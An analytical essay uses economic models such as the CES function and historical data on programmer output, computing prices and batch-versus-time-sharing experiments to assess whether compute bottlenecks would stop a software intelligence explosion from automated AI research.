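# What the history of programmer productivity says about automating AI research

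## The question and the model it tests

A software intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period of accelerating AI progress in which AI systems improve their own software while the stock of computing hardware stays fixed. Software here means the algorithms, data and methods behind an AI system, everything except the chips. Whether such a period is possible depends largely on a question from economics. If AI provided an almost unlimited number of researchers but the number of computers for testing their ideas stayed the same, would progress keep speeding up or level off?

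Nobody has observed that situation. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, attribute the disagreement among experts mainly to a lack of strong evidence. Computer programming offers an older case. Since the 1950s, programmers have worked with ever more computing power and with tools that took over more and more of the job. Their output might show how well computing power and human thought can replace each other, though how much it can show depends on the model behind the forecasts.

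### The feedback loop

Human researchers now produce most of the ideas behind software progress, which includes better network designs, training methods, data, and programs that let a model use tools. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, asks what happens once an AI system can do every task that a remote research worker at an AI company does. In this scenario, copies of the system take over the research and find an improvement that makes it more capable or lets it run on less computing power. The same chips can then run more copies, or better ones, which find the next improvement sooner.

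*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's chips could supply an automated workforce equivalent to about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that frontier AI companies employ. The estimate divides the roughly 10^13 tokens (word fragments) the chips can generate in a day by the roughly 500,000 tokens an AI system produces when working on research engineering tasks for up to eight hours. It assumes that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than current ones.

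Each improvement in software adds research capacity, but the next improvement is harder to find because the easy ideas have been used up. Economists summarise the balance between these effects with the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If r is above 1, each round of improvement adds more research capacity than the next round needs, and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, progress fades.

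Full automation therefore does not guarantee an explosion. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term recursive self-improvement for an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy. A company could reach that point and still see progress slow down. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate the strength of the loop from elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent. They multiply the effect of better algorithms on AI capabilities by the effect of those capabilities on the rate of new algorithmic discoveries, then add the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones. If the total exceeds 1, the acceleration sustains itself. Their rough calibration puts the total below 1 at present, but rising. Any of these effects can also weaken as some other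 input runs short.

### Why fixed experiment compute might stop it

The input most likely to run short is experiment compute, the computing power researchers use to test ideas rather than to train or serve the finished model. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* notes that the r > 1 threshold omits this input and assumes that thinking alone drives progress. But machine learning is an empirical field, and a researcher usually has to train a model to find out whether a new training method beats the old one.

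Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out the sceptic's case before arguing against it. A laboratory with millions of automated researchers would waste very little, because it could choose its experiments carefully and abandon the bad ones early. But once it had made those gains, the number of experiments its chips could run would limit what it learned. Ideas also get harder to find, so each advance would need more experiments than the last, and progress on a fixed stock of chips would slow.

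A good reply is that when algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability, so the supposedly fixed input grows along with the research labour. The sceptic can answer that the experiments that matter are those close in size to the largest training runs. Efficiency gains make those runs more powerful without increasing the number of experiments near that size. Chan and colleagues think the limited data available rule out a software explosion if experiments must grow in step with frontier training runs, but they consider it unknown whether experiments must do so. Small experiments already allow some extrapolation to large scales.

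Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the possibility that much of the measured gain in efficiency comes from a handful of innovations whose benefit grows with the scale of training. These would add less efficiency if scale stopped growing.

### The CES function and its ceiling

To turn this argument into numbers, economists borrow a formula from the study of production, the CES function (for "constant elasticity of substitution"):

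Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Ordinarily, Y is economic output, K is capital such as machines, and L is labour. Applied to AI research, Y is the pace of software progress, K is experiment compute, and L is research labour, whether people or AI systems supply it. Setting today's amounts of K and L to 1 makes Y equal to 1 as well, so Y = 5 means progress at five times today's pace. The weight α lies between 0 and 1. At today's amounts of compute and labour, it equals the elasticity of progress with respect to compute, so with α = 0.5, one percent more compute speeds progress by half a percent, as does one percent more labour.

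The substitution parameter ρ governs how well one input can stand in for the other. The same information often appears as the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage change in the ratio of the two inputs used when their relative price changes by one percent. If wages rise by 10% relative to the price of compute, and laboratories respond by using about 5% more compute per researcher, σ is about 0.5. The conversion runs

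σ = 1/(1 − ρ) and ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The inputs are complements when σ is below 1 (so ρ is negative), which means each is worth less without more of the other. They are substitutes when σ is above 1 (so ρ is positive).

Now hold compute at K = 1 and let research labour grow without limit. The first term inside the brackets stays at α. If ρ is negative, L^ρ is one divided by a growing number, so the second term shrinks towards zero. What remains is

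Y → α^(1/ρ),

the speed ceiling. No quantity of researchers can push progress past it.

When ρ = −1, the formula becomes Y = 1/(α/K + (1 − α)/L), which describes a project that alternates between thinking and waiting for results. With α = 0.5, the project spends half its time on each. Even infinitely fast thinking would eliminate only the thinking half, so the project would run at most twice as fast. The constraint is weaker when ρ is closer to zero, because people can rearrange the work to wait less.

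The table below gives the ceiling for α = 0.5, the value Forethought uses, along with the pace at three finite amounts of labour. All figures are multiples of today's pace with compute unchanged.

| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times | Speed ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | about 6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
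| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |

The bottom row is the Cobb-Douglas function, Y = K^α L^(1 − α), which CES becomes as ρ approaches zero. The inputs multiply instead of adding, so no separate compute term remains when labour becomes abundant. With K = 1 and α = 0.5, progress is proportional to the square root of labour, so returns to labour diminish but progress has no upper limit. A hundredfold increase in researchers makes progress ten times faster, and a further hundredfold increase makes it ten times faster again.

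A small difference in ρ thus separates a ceiling of 6, which roughly corresponds to an estimate for American manufacturing that sceptics have used, from one of 1,024. But small changes in labour barely distinguish the rows. Doubling the researchers gives 1.33 times the pace at ρ = −1 and 1.41 times under Cobb-Douglas, a difference that measurement error could easily hide. Forethought points out that economists often estimate ρ from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies by only about a factor of two, whereas an explosion would raise it by several orders of magnitude. This is a large part of programming's appeal as a test, since its ratio of inputs changed greatly.

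Forethought also argues that the exact value of ρ matters little between −0.2 and 0 until research labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude. That threshold seems too high, because at a thousandfold increase, roughly the step from thousands of researchers to millions, the table already gives 10 for ρ = −0.2 and 32 for ρ = 0. The ceiling also depends on the weight α, and at ρ = −0.4 it is about 20 if α is 0.3 and about 2.4 if α is 0.7.

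CES describes a single period, with certain inputs going in and a certain pace coming out. It contains no feedback. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* makes this point and suggests the remedy, which is to place the CES function inside an equation for how the stock of ideas grows. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, do so. In their model

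dA/dt = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ,

where A is the quality of algorithms, F is the CES function, and θ is a constant. The exponent φ captures whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder, and λ, at most 1, is a penalty for many researchers working in parallel. After automation L grows in proportion to A, since better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers. Compute stays put. Explosive growth then requires:

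- φ > 1, if σ is below 1;
- φ + (1 − α)λ > 1, if σ equals 1;
- φ + λ > 1, if σ is above 1.

If labour and compute are complements, the condition is hard to meet. F has a ceiling, so extra researchers eventually add nothing, and growth can keep accelerating only if discoveries speed up further discovery by themselves. In that case a fixed team of human researchers would also produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible. Cobb-Douglas has no ceiling, but it still requires higher returns to research than easy substitution does. With α = 0.5, those returns, measured against labour and compute together, must exceed 2 instead of 1.

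Even with a ceiling, progress could accelerate greatly for a time. At 30 times today's pace, a year's advances would take less than two weeks. The disagreement is therefore about how high the ceiling is as well as whether it exists.

### Why programming is a candidate test

Programming and AI research follow the same basic cycle. Someone has an idea, writes it as code, runs it, and waits to see whether it works. In the punched-card era, waiting took up most of the time. Bowley (2026) describes in *Coding has never been the bottleneck* how programmers submitted programs to a queue, waited hours or even days for results, and had to repeat the whole cycle after any mistake. They were short of computing power in much the same way as AI researchers waiting for training runs are now.

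Over the following decades, compute per programmer, the computing power available to one programmer for development work, rose by many orders of magnitude. Meanwhile, tools took over parts of the work. The Fortran compiler turned formulas into the machine instructions that programmers had been writing by hand. By 1958 it was generating over half of the code running on IBM computers, according to a survey cited in Haldar's account of its adoption. Few other occupations have seen both changes on such a scale.

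Over the history of programming, compute became abundant while labour stayed scarce. A software intelligence explosion would reverse this, making labour abundant relative to compute. The programming record can therefore show directly what happens when people get far more computing power, but not what happens when a million people have to share a fixed amount of it.

The CES function connects the two cases because it treats labour and compute alike. If labour is fixed at 1 and compute grows without limit, the ceiling becomes (1 − α)^(1/ρ), which for α = 0.5 gives exactly the figures in the last column of the table. In principle, one could estimate ρ from programmers with abundant computing power and use it to predict what abundant researchers could do with limited computing power. But the formula assumes this symmetry, and nobody has established it for research. A programmer whose computer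 becomes a million times faster still has to find out what the customer wants, while a million researchers sharing one computer might learn to get by with smaller experiments. The limit on the programmer's output is therefore weak evidence of how well the researchers would cope.

Economists had already considered the programming side of the problem, a shortage of people, in AI research. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) models research in which compute grows faster than the number of scientists. It uses a Cobb-Douglas function, and if scientists are harder to replace than that function assumes, the best plan would spend more on them. A low elasticity of substitution (σ) between scientists and compute can lead to a shortage of either, and the two shortages call for opposite remedies.

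The historical comparison also misses changes in the quality of labour. Programmers in 1990 were not a thousand times cleverer or faster-thinking than those in 1960. In an explosion, AI researchers would become more capable and faster as well as more numerous. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* treats the size of that effect as probably the most important unknown, and one with no historical analogue.

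### Faster machines and automating tools

People draw two different inferences from the programming record, and the two need different evidence.

The inference from faster machines concerns compute and labour as separate inputs. The test is to give the same programmer a much faster computer, leave the rest of the job unchanged, and measure how much more useful software they produce. If the gain is small, the programmer's thinking was the limit and extra compute could not replace it, which points to a low σ between compute and labour. Applying that σ to AI research requires the symmetry described above. It also requires a decent guess at α, since a small gain might mean only that compute never mattered much to programming.

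Tools such as compilers take over some of a programmer's tasks, and the programmer moves to those that remain. If output rises only modestly after tools have taken over much of the old work, the remaining tasks are limiting it, and partial automation of AI research might also bring only modest gains. In *Coding Agents as a Continuation of the Normal Technological Development*, DeLong treats today's AI coding systems as a continuation of these earlier tools. *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* similarly describes AI research as a process in which specialised tools automate routine tasks and make new ones possible.

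Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, formalises the tool argument. If AI supplies unlimited labour for a share s of research tasks and people do the rest, research capacity can rise to at most (1 − s)^(−1/(1 − σ)) times what people could do alone. The parameter σ measures substitution between tasks, and Tadepalli sets it at 0.61. Automating half the tasks then raises capacity by at most a factor of about 6, and automating nine tenths by at most a factor of about 370. The ceiling rises as automation spreads, so the speed of automation matters as much as its extent at any moment. An explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations, but Tadepalli deliberately leaves experiment compute out of the model.

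Once AI can do all the research, human tasks no longer limit progress, but the limit from experiment compute remains. Compilers are therefore poor evidence about compute bottlenecks, whatever they show about partial automation. An elasticity of substitution also applies only to a particular pair of inputs. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* reports a σ of 0.25 between AI and human effort in software production, and it would be a mistake to use that number for compute and research labour.

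A compiler uses machine time to do what a programmer used to do by hand, so cheap computing made such tools practical. Programmers therefore got faster machines and better tools in the same years, and comparing their output in 1960 and 1990 measures the combined effect. Separating the two effects requires changing the machine while keeping the tools the same, or the reverse.

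## Decades of records on programmer output and computing power

Even the combined gain from faster machines and better tools is hard to measure. By one measure, output per programmer rose about 40-fold between 1972 and 2003. In the large project databases, which cover somewhat later years, results range from a rise of a third to a fall of more than half. These estimates differ largely because they count different things as output. The price of computing is easier to track, and it fell by a factor of thousands at least between 1972 and 2003.

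### What programmers wrote in the 1960s

The best-known early figures on programmer output appear in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) by Fred Brooks, who had managed development of OS/360, the operating system for IBM's System/360 computers. Most of these figures count program words or instructions per person per year. A word is a unit of memory that held roughly one machine instruction. Programmers wrote these instructions by hand in assembly language, in which each line stands for a single step by the machine.

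| Project | Kind of software | Output per person-year |
|---|---|---|
| Nine large systems at IBM (Joel Aron) | Many, some or few interactions between programmers | 750, 2,500 or 5,000 instructions |
| Bell Labs telephone exchange (John Harr) | Control programs | 515–630 words |
| Bell Labs telephone exchange (John Harr) | Compiler and data assembler | 2,230–2,270 words |
| OS/360 | Control programs | 600–800 instructions |
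| OS/360 | Language translators | 2,000–3,000 instructions |
| Multics, at MIT (Fernando Corbató) | Whole operating system, in the language PL/I | 1,200 lines |

Aron's figures were twice as high, but they left out system testing, so Brooks suggests halving them for comparison. The assembly-language rates then come to 2 to 20 instructions per working day.

A long-run average of programmer output could move several-fold just because the mix of projects changed. Brooks's rule of thumb was that compilers are three times as hard to write as ordinary applications, and operating systems three times as hard as compilers. Output also depends on the size of the job. In a study by Sackman, Erikson and Grant, programmers working alone took about 178 hours to write and debug programs averaging 3,200 words. At that pace a programmer would produce 35,800 statements a year. Brooks calls such extrapolation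 meaningless because it leaves out planning, documentation and fitting the program together with other people's work.

### Lines of code and function points

*Software productivity progress during the first decade of the 21st Century* cites a 1992 IEEE standard that defines software productivity as units of output divided by units of input. Hours of work are an adequate measure of input. Most studies measure output in lines of code or function points.

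The trouble with lines of code shows up in even a tiny program. Suppose a company wants to add up its weekly wages by multiplying each employee's hours by an hourly rate. A simple high-level language needs three lines:

```
total = 0
for i = 1 to n
    total = total + hours[i] * rate[i]
```

Assembly language for a simple imaginary machine needs nine:

```
      CLEAR  TOTAL      set the total to zero
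      SETX   1          start with employee 1
NEXT  LOAD   HOURS,X    fetch this employee's hours
      MULT   RATE,X     multiply by the hourly rate
      ADD    TOTAL      add the total so far
      STORE  TOTAL      save the new total
      INCX              move to the next employee
      CMPX   N          compare with the number of employees
      JLE    NEXT       repeat if any are left
```

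A programmer who finishes 1,200 lines a year in either language would complete 133 programs of this size in assembly language or 400 in the high-level language. The high-level language triples useful output without changing the number of lines written per year.

Early evidence suggests that programmers wrote about the same number of statements a year in different languages. According to Brooks's *Notes and References*, W. M. Taliaffero found a constant rate of 2,400 statements a year in assembly language, Fortran and Cobol. Corbató's figure of 1,200 lines a year is also in the middle of the assembly-language range, but each line was equivalent to three to five words of handwritten code.

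Lines of code per hour can even fall while useful output rises. Besides writing the wage program, somebody must find out how the company pays overtime and check the totals. If the whole job takes 90 minutes with nine lines of assembly language and 45 minutes with three lines of the high-level language, the programmer's rate drops from six lines an hour to four, although the company gets its program in half the time.

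Function points avoid this problem by ignoring the code. A trained counter reads the requirements and gives points for each input, output, query and store of data that users need, with more points for complicated ones, so the wage program gets the same score in both languages. But function points miss much of the work that adds no new function, such as making a system faster or more secure. Premraj, Kitchenham and colleagues call them "the least bad alternative" in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Productivity Over Time*. Software metrics in general are in poor shape, as the consultant Capers Jones argues in his review *The Mess of Software Metrics* (2014).

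### Project databases since the late 1970s

Quantitative Software Management (QSM), Lawrence Putnam's consulting company, has collected project data from its clients since 1978. QSM's *Long Term Trends in Software Development* (2024) covers more than 10,000 business systems, such as payroll and order entry, completed since 1980. The last column below is the average number of lines divided by the average number of hours.

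| Decade | Hours per project | New or modified lines | Lines per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980s | 17,328 | 71,500 | 4.1 |
| 1990s | 14,079 | 64,100 | 4.6 |
| 2000s | 8,454 | 33,900 | 4.0 |
| 2010s | 9,213 | 23,500 | 2.6 |

Output per hour fell by almost 40% between the 1980s and the 2010s. More concise languages cannot fully explain the drop, because function points per hour also fell by about 23%: function points per project fell by 59%, while hours fell by 47%. However, the projects that reported function points may differ from the rest.

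QSM prefers an index based on Putnam's formula for productivity, which QSM's *Familiar Metric Management* gives as

size / (effort^(1/3) × time^(4/3)).

A project scores higher on the index if it finishes sooner with the same size and effort. The average score rose from 14.8 in the 1980s to 16.6 in the 1990s, then fell to about 13.5, where it has stayed since 2000. QSM suspects that projects to fix the year-2000 date problem inflated the 1990s average because they needed little original design.

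Putting the decade averages into the same formula gives a rise of about 20% from the 1980s to the 2010s, because the average schedule fell from 16.5 months to 7.3. QSM calculates its index for a narrower set of project phases, so the index need not match this result, but it is awkward that the direction of the trend depends on such choices.

The International Software Benchmarking Standards Group (ISBSG), which gathers project data from around the world, found a steeper decline. Its *Independent report reveals IT industry productivity is worse now* (2011) draws on nearly 6,000 projects and shows that productivity fell 66% between 1989 and 2009. A developer delivered ten functional units of software a month in the early 1990s, but only four by 2008.

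Finnish data, by contrast, suggest that productivity rose by about a third. Premraj and colleagues found that 206 projects from 1978–94 averaged 0.177 function points an hour, while 401 projects from 1997–2003 averaged 0.233. The early data are thin, with only one project in some years. The mix of projects also shifted towards insurance, one of the least productive sectors, which would hide some of the gain. After adjusting for business sector and type of project, the researchers found that productivity rose until the early 1990s, fell until about 1997, and then rose more slowly.

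Differences in which companies send in data may explain much of the disagreement. QSM does not consider its contributors representative, since most companies keep no data. Among organisations building business systems, it found a tenfold gap in Putnam's measure between those one standard deviation below average and those one standard deviation above, so a modest change in which companies contribute could produce any of these trends. QSM's lines of code per person-month fell by 40% between 1994 and 1996, and a separate survey by Howard Rubin showed a 59% drop, but it is hard to believe that programmers lost that much productivity in two years.

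The shrinking size of projects also makes the decline hard to interpret, because the evidence conflicts on whether small projects are more productive. QSM's *Analysis of Function Point Trends* finds that large projects are more productive, so shrinkage would explain part of the decline. But large projects are also more likely to be cancelled, and a database of completed projects omits those failures. One study that Brooks cites found that effort rises with the 1.5 power of program size. Cutting a project to a third of its size should then raise output per hour by about 70%, which would make the underlying decline worse than it looks. The Finnish projects show an exponent of 0.96, which is statistically indistinguishable from 1, the value at which size would make no difference to output per hour.

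QSM's figures also leave out reused code. The 2019 edition of QSM's *Long Term Trends from 40 Years of Completed Software Project Data* estimates that the reused share rose from about 40% in the 1980s to about 50% in the 2000s. The 2014 edition reported a fall from 50% to 35%, before QSM added more old projects to the database. Even with the newer estimate, counting reused code would raise output in the 2000s by only a fifth relative to the 1980s.

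These databases probably understate the gains. A payroll system from 1985 ran overnight on a single mainframe, while a modern one may have a web interface and connect to several other systems. Function points capture only part of that extra work. Still, the databases make it hard to argue that programmers as a group have become dozens of times more productive at the work they now do.

### Smaragdakis's six-year rule

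Holding the task fixed is one way to avoid the problem of units. *Yannis's Law* (Smaragdakis, 2003) does this with a small program that the computer scientist David Parnas described in 1972. The program takes a list of lines, produces every rotation of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints the results in alphabetical order. Parnas thought a good programmer could write it in a week or two. In 2003, Yannis Smaragdakis expected a good programmer to need no more than an hour or two.

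Going from a 40-hour week to one hour over 31 years is a 40-fold improvement, or about 12.5% a year, which gives the rule that programmer productivity doubles every six years. Other values within the ranges give different doubling times. Going from one week to two hours is a 20-fold improvement, with a doubling time of about seven years, while going from two weeks to one hour is an 80-fold improvement, with a doubling time of about five years.

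*Programmer Productivity is Accelerating* (2007) objects that the rule rests on a single data point. Smaragdakis did intend the rule to provoke rather than to predict. Neither of the two times was measured, and the later one partly defines what counts as a good programmer. The task also suits modern tools, because most languages now have sorting and text handling built in. Smaragdakis anticipates this objection and fairly points out that none of these tools is specific to the problem. But a small program with a complete specification still avoids most of what slows down large projects.

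The factor of 40 is therefore a reasonable estimate of how much faster a good programmer can now do a small job from 1972. It is probably too high for programming as a whole, since people now ask for different and more complicated software. Smaragdakis credits the gain to reusable software, better tools, languages, and education, and faster machines that let programmers choose convenient solutions over efficient ones, but does not estimate how much each contributed.

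### The falling price of computing

In *The Progress of Computing*, the economist William Nordhaus (2002) also held the task fixed as far as possible, by measuring the cost of standard calculations using data on 187 devices. For the earliest machines, he used the time they took to add two numbers. He linked those times to broader formulas for mid-century computers and to benchmark programs for modern ones. Computing power per constant dollar grew by close to 50% a year from 1940 to 2002. At that average rate, it would have grown about 290,000-fold over the 31 years of Smaragdakis's comparison.

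Other methods give much smaller numbers. Economists often estimate what buyers pay for each feature of a computer, such as memory or disk space, to adjust prices for quality. *Early research on economies of scale for computer systems* (2025) cites two price series adjusted this way. In Robert Gordon's series, mainframe prices fell by a factor of 922 between 1951 and 1983. In the other, personal computer prices fell by about 27% a year between 1976 and 1999. Joining the two series at 1983 and extending the second to 2003 gives a price drop of about 5,000-fold between 1972 and 2003.

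Nordhaus's measure mainly covers the processor and memory. It leaves out storage and input/output equipment, which made up most of the cost of some systems. This equipment improved more slowly, so programmers who spent their time waiting for a card reader or a disk would have seen less improvement than the measure suggests. Even so, a factor of 5,000 is more than a hundred times Smaragdakis's factor of 40.

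The price of computing kept falling after Nordhaus's study ended. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended the series to 2022 and found that chip performance had risen about a hundredfold since 2000. The decline in cost slowed only from the mid-2010s. Growth in the speed at which a chip finishes a single task slowed earlier, around 2005, while the number of tasks it could handle at once kept rising. A developer waiting for one long test benefits mainly from single-task speed. For the wider economy, Coyle and Hampton conclude that computing power is "in no way the binding constraint" on productivity and point instead to skills and organisation.

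### The number of programmers

DeLong puts the number of programmers in the United States at 80,000 in 1965, 500,000 in 1995 and 2.5 million in 2025, which implies growth of about 6% a year up to 1995 and 5% afterwards. DeLong gives no source, but the 1965 figure is consistent with other evidence. Ensmenger and Aspray's *Software as Labor Process* quotes a 1967 industry study that found 100,000 programmers. In the early 1950s the whole field had 2,000 to 4,000 jobs.

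The occupation changed as it grew. DeLong's 2025 total combines 2.25 million software developers with 250,000 people whose job title is still computer programmer. Many developers now run the systems they build and respond when they fail, so their hours include work that a programmer in 1965 would not have done.

Employers struggled to hire throughout the early decades. Between 1956 and 1961 the System Development Corporation, which wrote software for the SAGE air-defence system, trained 7,000 programmers and analysts itself. In 1967 *Fortune* reported that competition had made programming probably the best-paid technical occupation in the country. Because pay was rising, the price of computing fell even faster relative to labour than it did in dollars.

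Rapid hiring also slowed the growth of output per programmer somewhat, because it held down average experience. A workforce that grows by 6% a year doubles in under twelve years, so at any moment about half its members, or more if some have left, joined within the past twelve years.

### Boehm's cost curve

How much employers spent on machines relative to programmers is harder to establish. The usual reference is a 1973 graph by the software engineer Barry Boehm, which shows software taking over most of the cost of computer systems. *Hardware/Software cost ratio folklore* (2023) fits an S-shaped formula to his curve, which puts software's share at about 16% in 1955, 49% in 1965, 78% in 1973 and, as a forecast, 90% in 1985.

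Some evidence supported the curve. Boehm's 1972 report for the RAND Corporation gives three examples. The US Air Force estimated that it would spend three times as much on software as on hardware. NASA had recently spent $200 million on software and $100 million on hardware. One military command system needed $722 million of software for $50–100 million of hardware. Another RAND author, Armerding, had already written in *Computer Software* (1968) that software costs were approaching those of hardware and perhaps exceeding them. The curve's earliest points may come from a 1968 article by Werner Frank, which also contained a forecast.

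In 1982 Harvey Cragon criticized the graph in an article on "the myth of the hardware/software cost ratio". He cited several major groups of computer users whose recent spending was split between hardware and software much as in Boehm's figures for the early 1970s, so the predicted shift had not happened. He suggested that Boehm's data described projects that paid for a new system from scratch, often for a single installation. Software costs roughly the same to write however many machines run it. If a program costs $9 million and each machine costs $1 million, software accounts for 90% of the cost of one installation but only 8% of the cost of a hundred.

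Frank joined the dispute a year later, reproducing 15 graphs from articles that had treated Boehm's forecast as fact. He called the forecast "Myth No. 1" and accepted some of the blame. Boehm replied that Cragon had misread some points and that the two of them agreed on the main ones.

That seems possible, because both could be right about different systems. *Cost ratio for bespoke hardware+software* (2019) notes that the curve describes custom command systems for the Air Force, not commercial software, and that good data on the general question are lacking. Cragon's objection does rule out using the curve as a history of industry-wide spending. Even if the curve were accurate, it would also be a poor guide to programmers' working conditions, because its hardware costs include the machines delivered to the customer.

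### Development machines and delivered machines

Brooks distinguishes the "target" machine, which programmers are writing for, from the "vehicle" machines they work on. One computer can serve as both. During the development of OS/360, two older IBM computers stored the team's code, but final testing had to be done on the new System/360 machines. These sat idle for months until everyone began debugging at once. All 16 were then fully loaded, and managers had to ration time on them.

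Cheaper computing helped programmers in two ways. Faster development machines shortened the wait for results, and more powerful target machines, which run the finished software, let programmers write simple, wasteful code instead of fitting every program into a tiny memory. In *No Silver Bullet* (1986), Brooks attributes most of the big past gains in productivity to the removal of barriers such as severe hardware constraints, awkward languages and lack of machine time. The hardware constraints came largely from the target machine, and the lack of machine time from the development machine. Only the development machine corresponds to experiment compute in AI research, so the comparison has to exclude any gains that programmers owe to their customers' faster computers.

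Nobody seems to have tracked spending on development machines against programmers' pay over the long term, but some prices allow a rough comparison. Memory for an IBM Model 165 rented for about $12 per kilobyte per month, and Brooks thought a machine for debugging an operating system needed at least a million bytes. The memory alone would have cost about $12,000 a month, roughly what a programmer then earned in a year. Split among a team of fifteen, that would have been $800 a month each, not far below their salaries. By contrast, a company that gives a developer earning $150,000 a new $3,000 laptop every three years spends less than 1% of the developer's pay on the machine, although servers for testing can add a good deal.

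If spending per programmer fell, compute per programmer rose by a smaller factor than the price of compute fell. A tenfold fall in spending would reduce Nordhaus's figure of 290,000 to 29,000. Programmers also used to share computers. Before microprocessors, a computer a hundred times as fast could do a calculation about ten times as cheaply, a pattern known as Grosch's law, so organisations had reason to buy one large machine and make programmers queue for it. A personal computer avoids the queue but sits idle for most of the day, so the computing power available to each programmer has probably grown more than the amount they use.

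### Growth factors compared

The table covers 1972–2003 where the data allow. A factor below 1 means a decline. For compute per programmer, the low estimate combines the slower price series with a tenfold fall in spending per programmer, and the high estimate combines Nordhaus's series with no change in spending.

| Measure | Period | Growth factor | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the same small program (Smaragdakis) | 1972–2003 | 40 | 20 to 80 on his own ranges; one task, with neither time measured |
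| Function points per hour, Finland (Premraj and colleagues) | 1978–94 to 1997–2003 | 1.3 | Few early projects; changing mix of sectors |
| Function points per hour (QSM) | 1980s to 2010s | 0.8 | Calculated from averages that may cover different projects |
| New or modified lines per hour (QSM) | 1980s to 2010s | 0.6 | Ignores reuse and more concise languages; about 1.0 if the series stops in the 2000s |
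| Functional units per developer-month (ISBSG) | Early 1990s to 2008 | 0.4 | Depends on which organisations submit projects |
| Computing power per dollar (Nordhaus) | 1972–2003 | 290,000 | Uses the 1940–2002 average rate; about 5,000 with quality-adjusted prices |
| Programmers in the United States (DeLong) | 1972–2003 | 6 | Interpolated from unsourced counts; the occupation changed |
| Compute per programmer for development | 1972–2003 | 500 to 290,000 | No direct record; depends on assumed spending per programmer |

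## Experiments that gave programmers faster computers

Long-run output figures cannot separate the effect of faster computers from that of better tools. Several researchers came closer to doing so by changing how quickly programmers got results while keeping languages and tasks much the same. They found productivity gains from about 10% to a factor of three or more, mostly because programmers waited less. Many of the samples were tiny.

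### Batch processing and time-sharing

In the early 1960s most programmers still used batch processing, in which they submitted jobs to a queue and waited for the results. The wait was called the turnaround time. Time-sharing let many people use one computer at once from their own terminals by switching between them every fraction of a second. It needed more hardware and used some of the computer's capacity for the switching, so managers wanted to know whether it saved enough of programmers' time to pay for itself. Critics thought it would make programmers lazy.

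Sackman, Erikson and Grant (1966), in *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programing Performance*, described what they believed were the first controlled comparisons. In one, twelve programmers with an average of seven years' experience each wrote two programs. One program solved equations typed in by a user, and the other found the only path through a maze of 400 cells. Each programmer debugged one program on a time-sharing system and the other under simulated batch processing, in which a staff member ran the program and turnaround took two hours. Six people debugged each program in each condition.

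The other experiment gave nine trainees two easier problems. In the slower condition, trainees had to leave the system after every run and wait for a free terminal, usually for some minutes.

| Group and program | Debugging hours, time-sharing | Debugging hours, slower condition | Processor seconds, time-sharing | Processor seconds, slower condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced, equations | 34.5 | 50.2 | 1,266 | 907 |
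| Experienced, maze | 4.0 | 12.3 | 229 | 191 |
| Trainees, sorting | 0.7 | 4.7 | 11 | 109 |
| Trainees, cube puzzle | 9.2 | 13.6 | 290 | 875 |

Time-sharing did better on all four programs, but the statistical evidence is weak. The experienced programmers' difference in hours was not significant in the raw figures. It reached the 2.5% level only after the researchers took square roots, which reduces the influence of extreme values, and adjusted for how fast each person wrote code. The trainees' difference reached only the 13% level.

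But individuals differed far more than the two conditions did. The slowest experienced programmer took 170 hours to debug the equation program and the fastest took 6, a ratio of 28 to 1. According to the blog Shape of Code, this ratio became a well-known claim about programmers' ability. It overstates differences in ability because it combines results from batch processing and time-sharing, and from high-level and machine language.

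A single slow programmer can also change the result. The time-sharing scores for the equation program vary too little to include the 170-hour case, so that person must have been in the batch group. The other five batch programmers averaged about 26 hours, less than the time-sharing average of 34.5. The maze result depends less on one person. Without the slowest batch programmer, who took 26 hours, the batch group still averaged about 9.6 hours, compared with 4.0 for time-sharing.

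The hours in the table include time spent waiting for results, and that waiting could explain the whole difference for the experienced programmers. The extra 15.7 hours on the equation program equal about eight two-hour waits, and the extra 8.3 hours on the maze equal about four. Someone who did other useful work during those waits would have lost much less time. Lampson's *A Critique of "An Exploratory Investigation of Programmer Performance"* faulted an earlier account of this experiment for failing to consider what its numbers meant.

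The trainees' results are harder to explain by waiting alone. Sackman and colleagues note that they saved considerably more time than they had spent waiting for a terminal, perhaps because they no longer had to keep reminding themselves of the problem. However, the trainees had learned to program mainly on time-sharing systems, as Sackman acknowledged in a later review (AFIPS, 1968).

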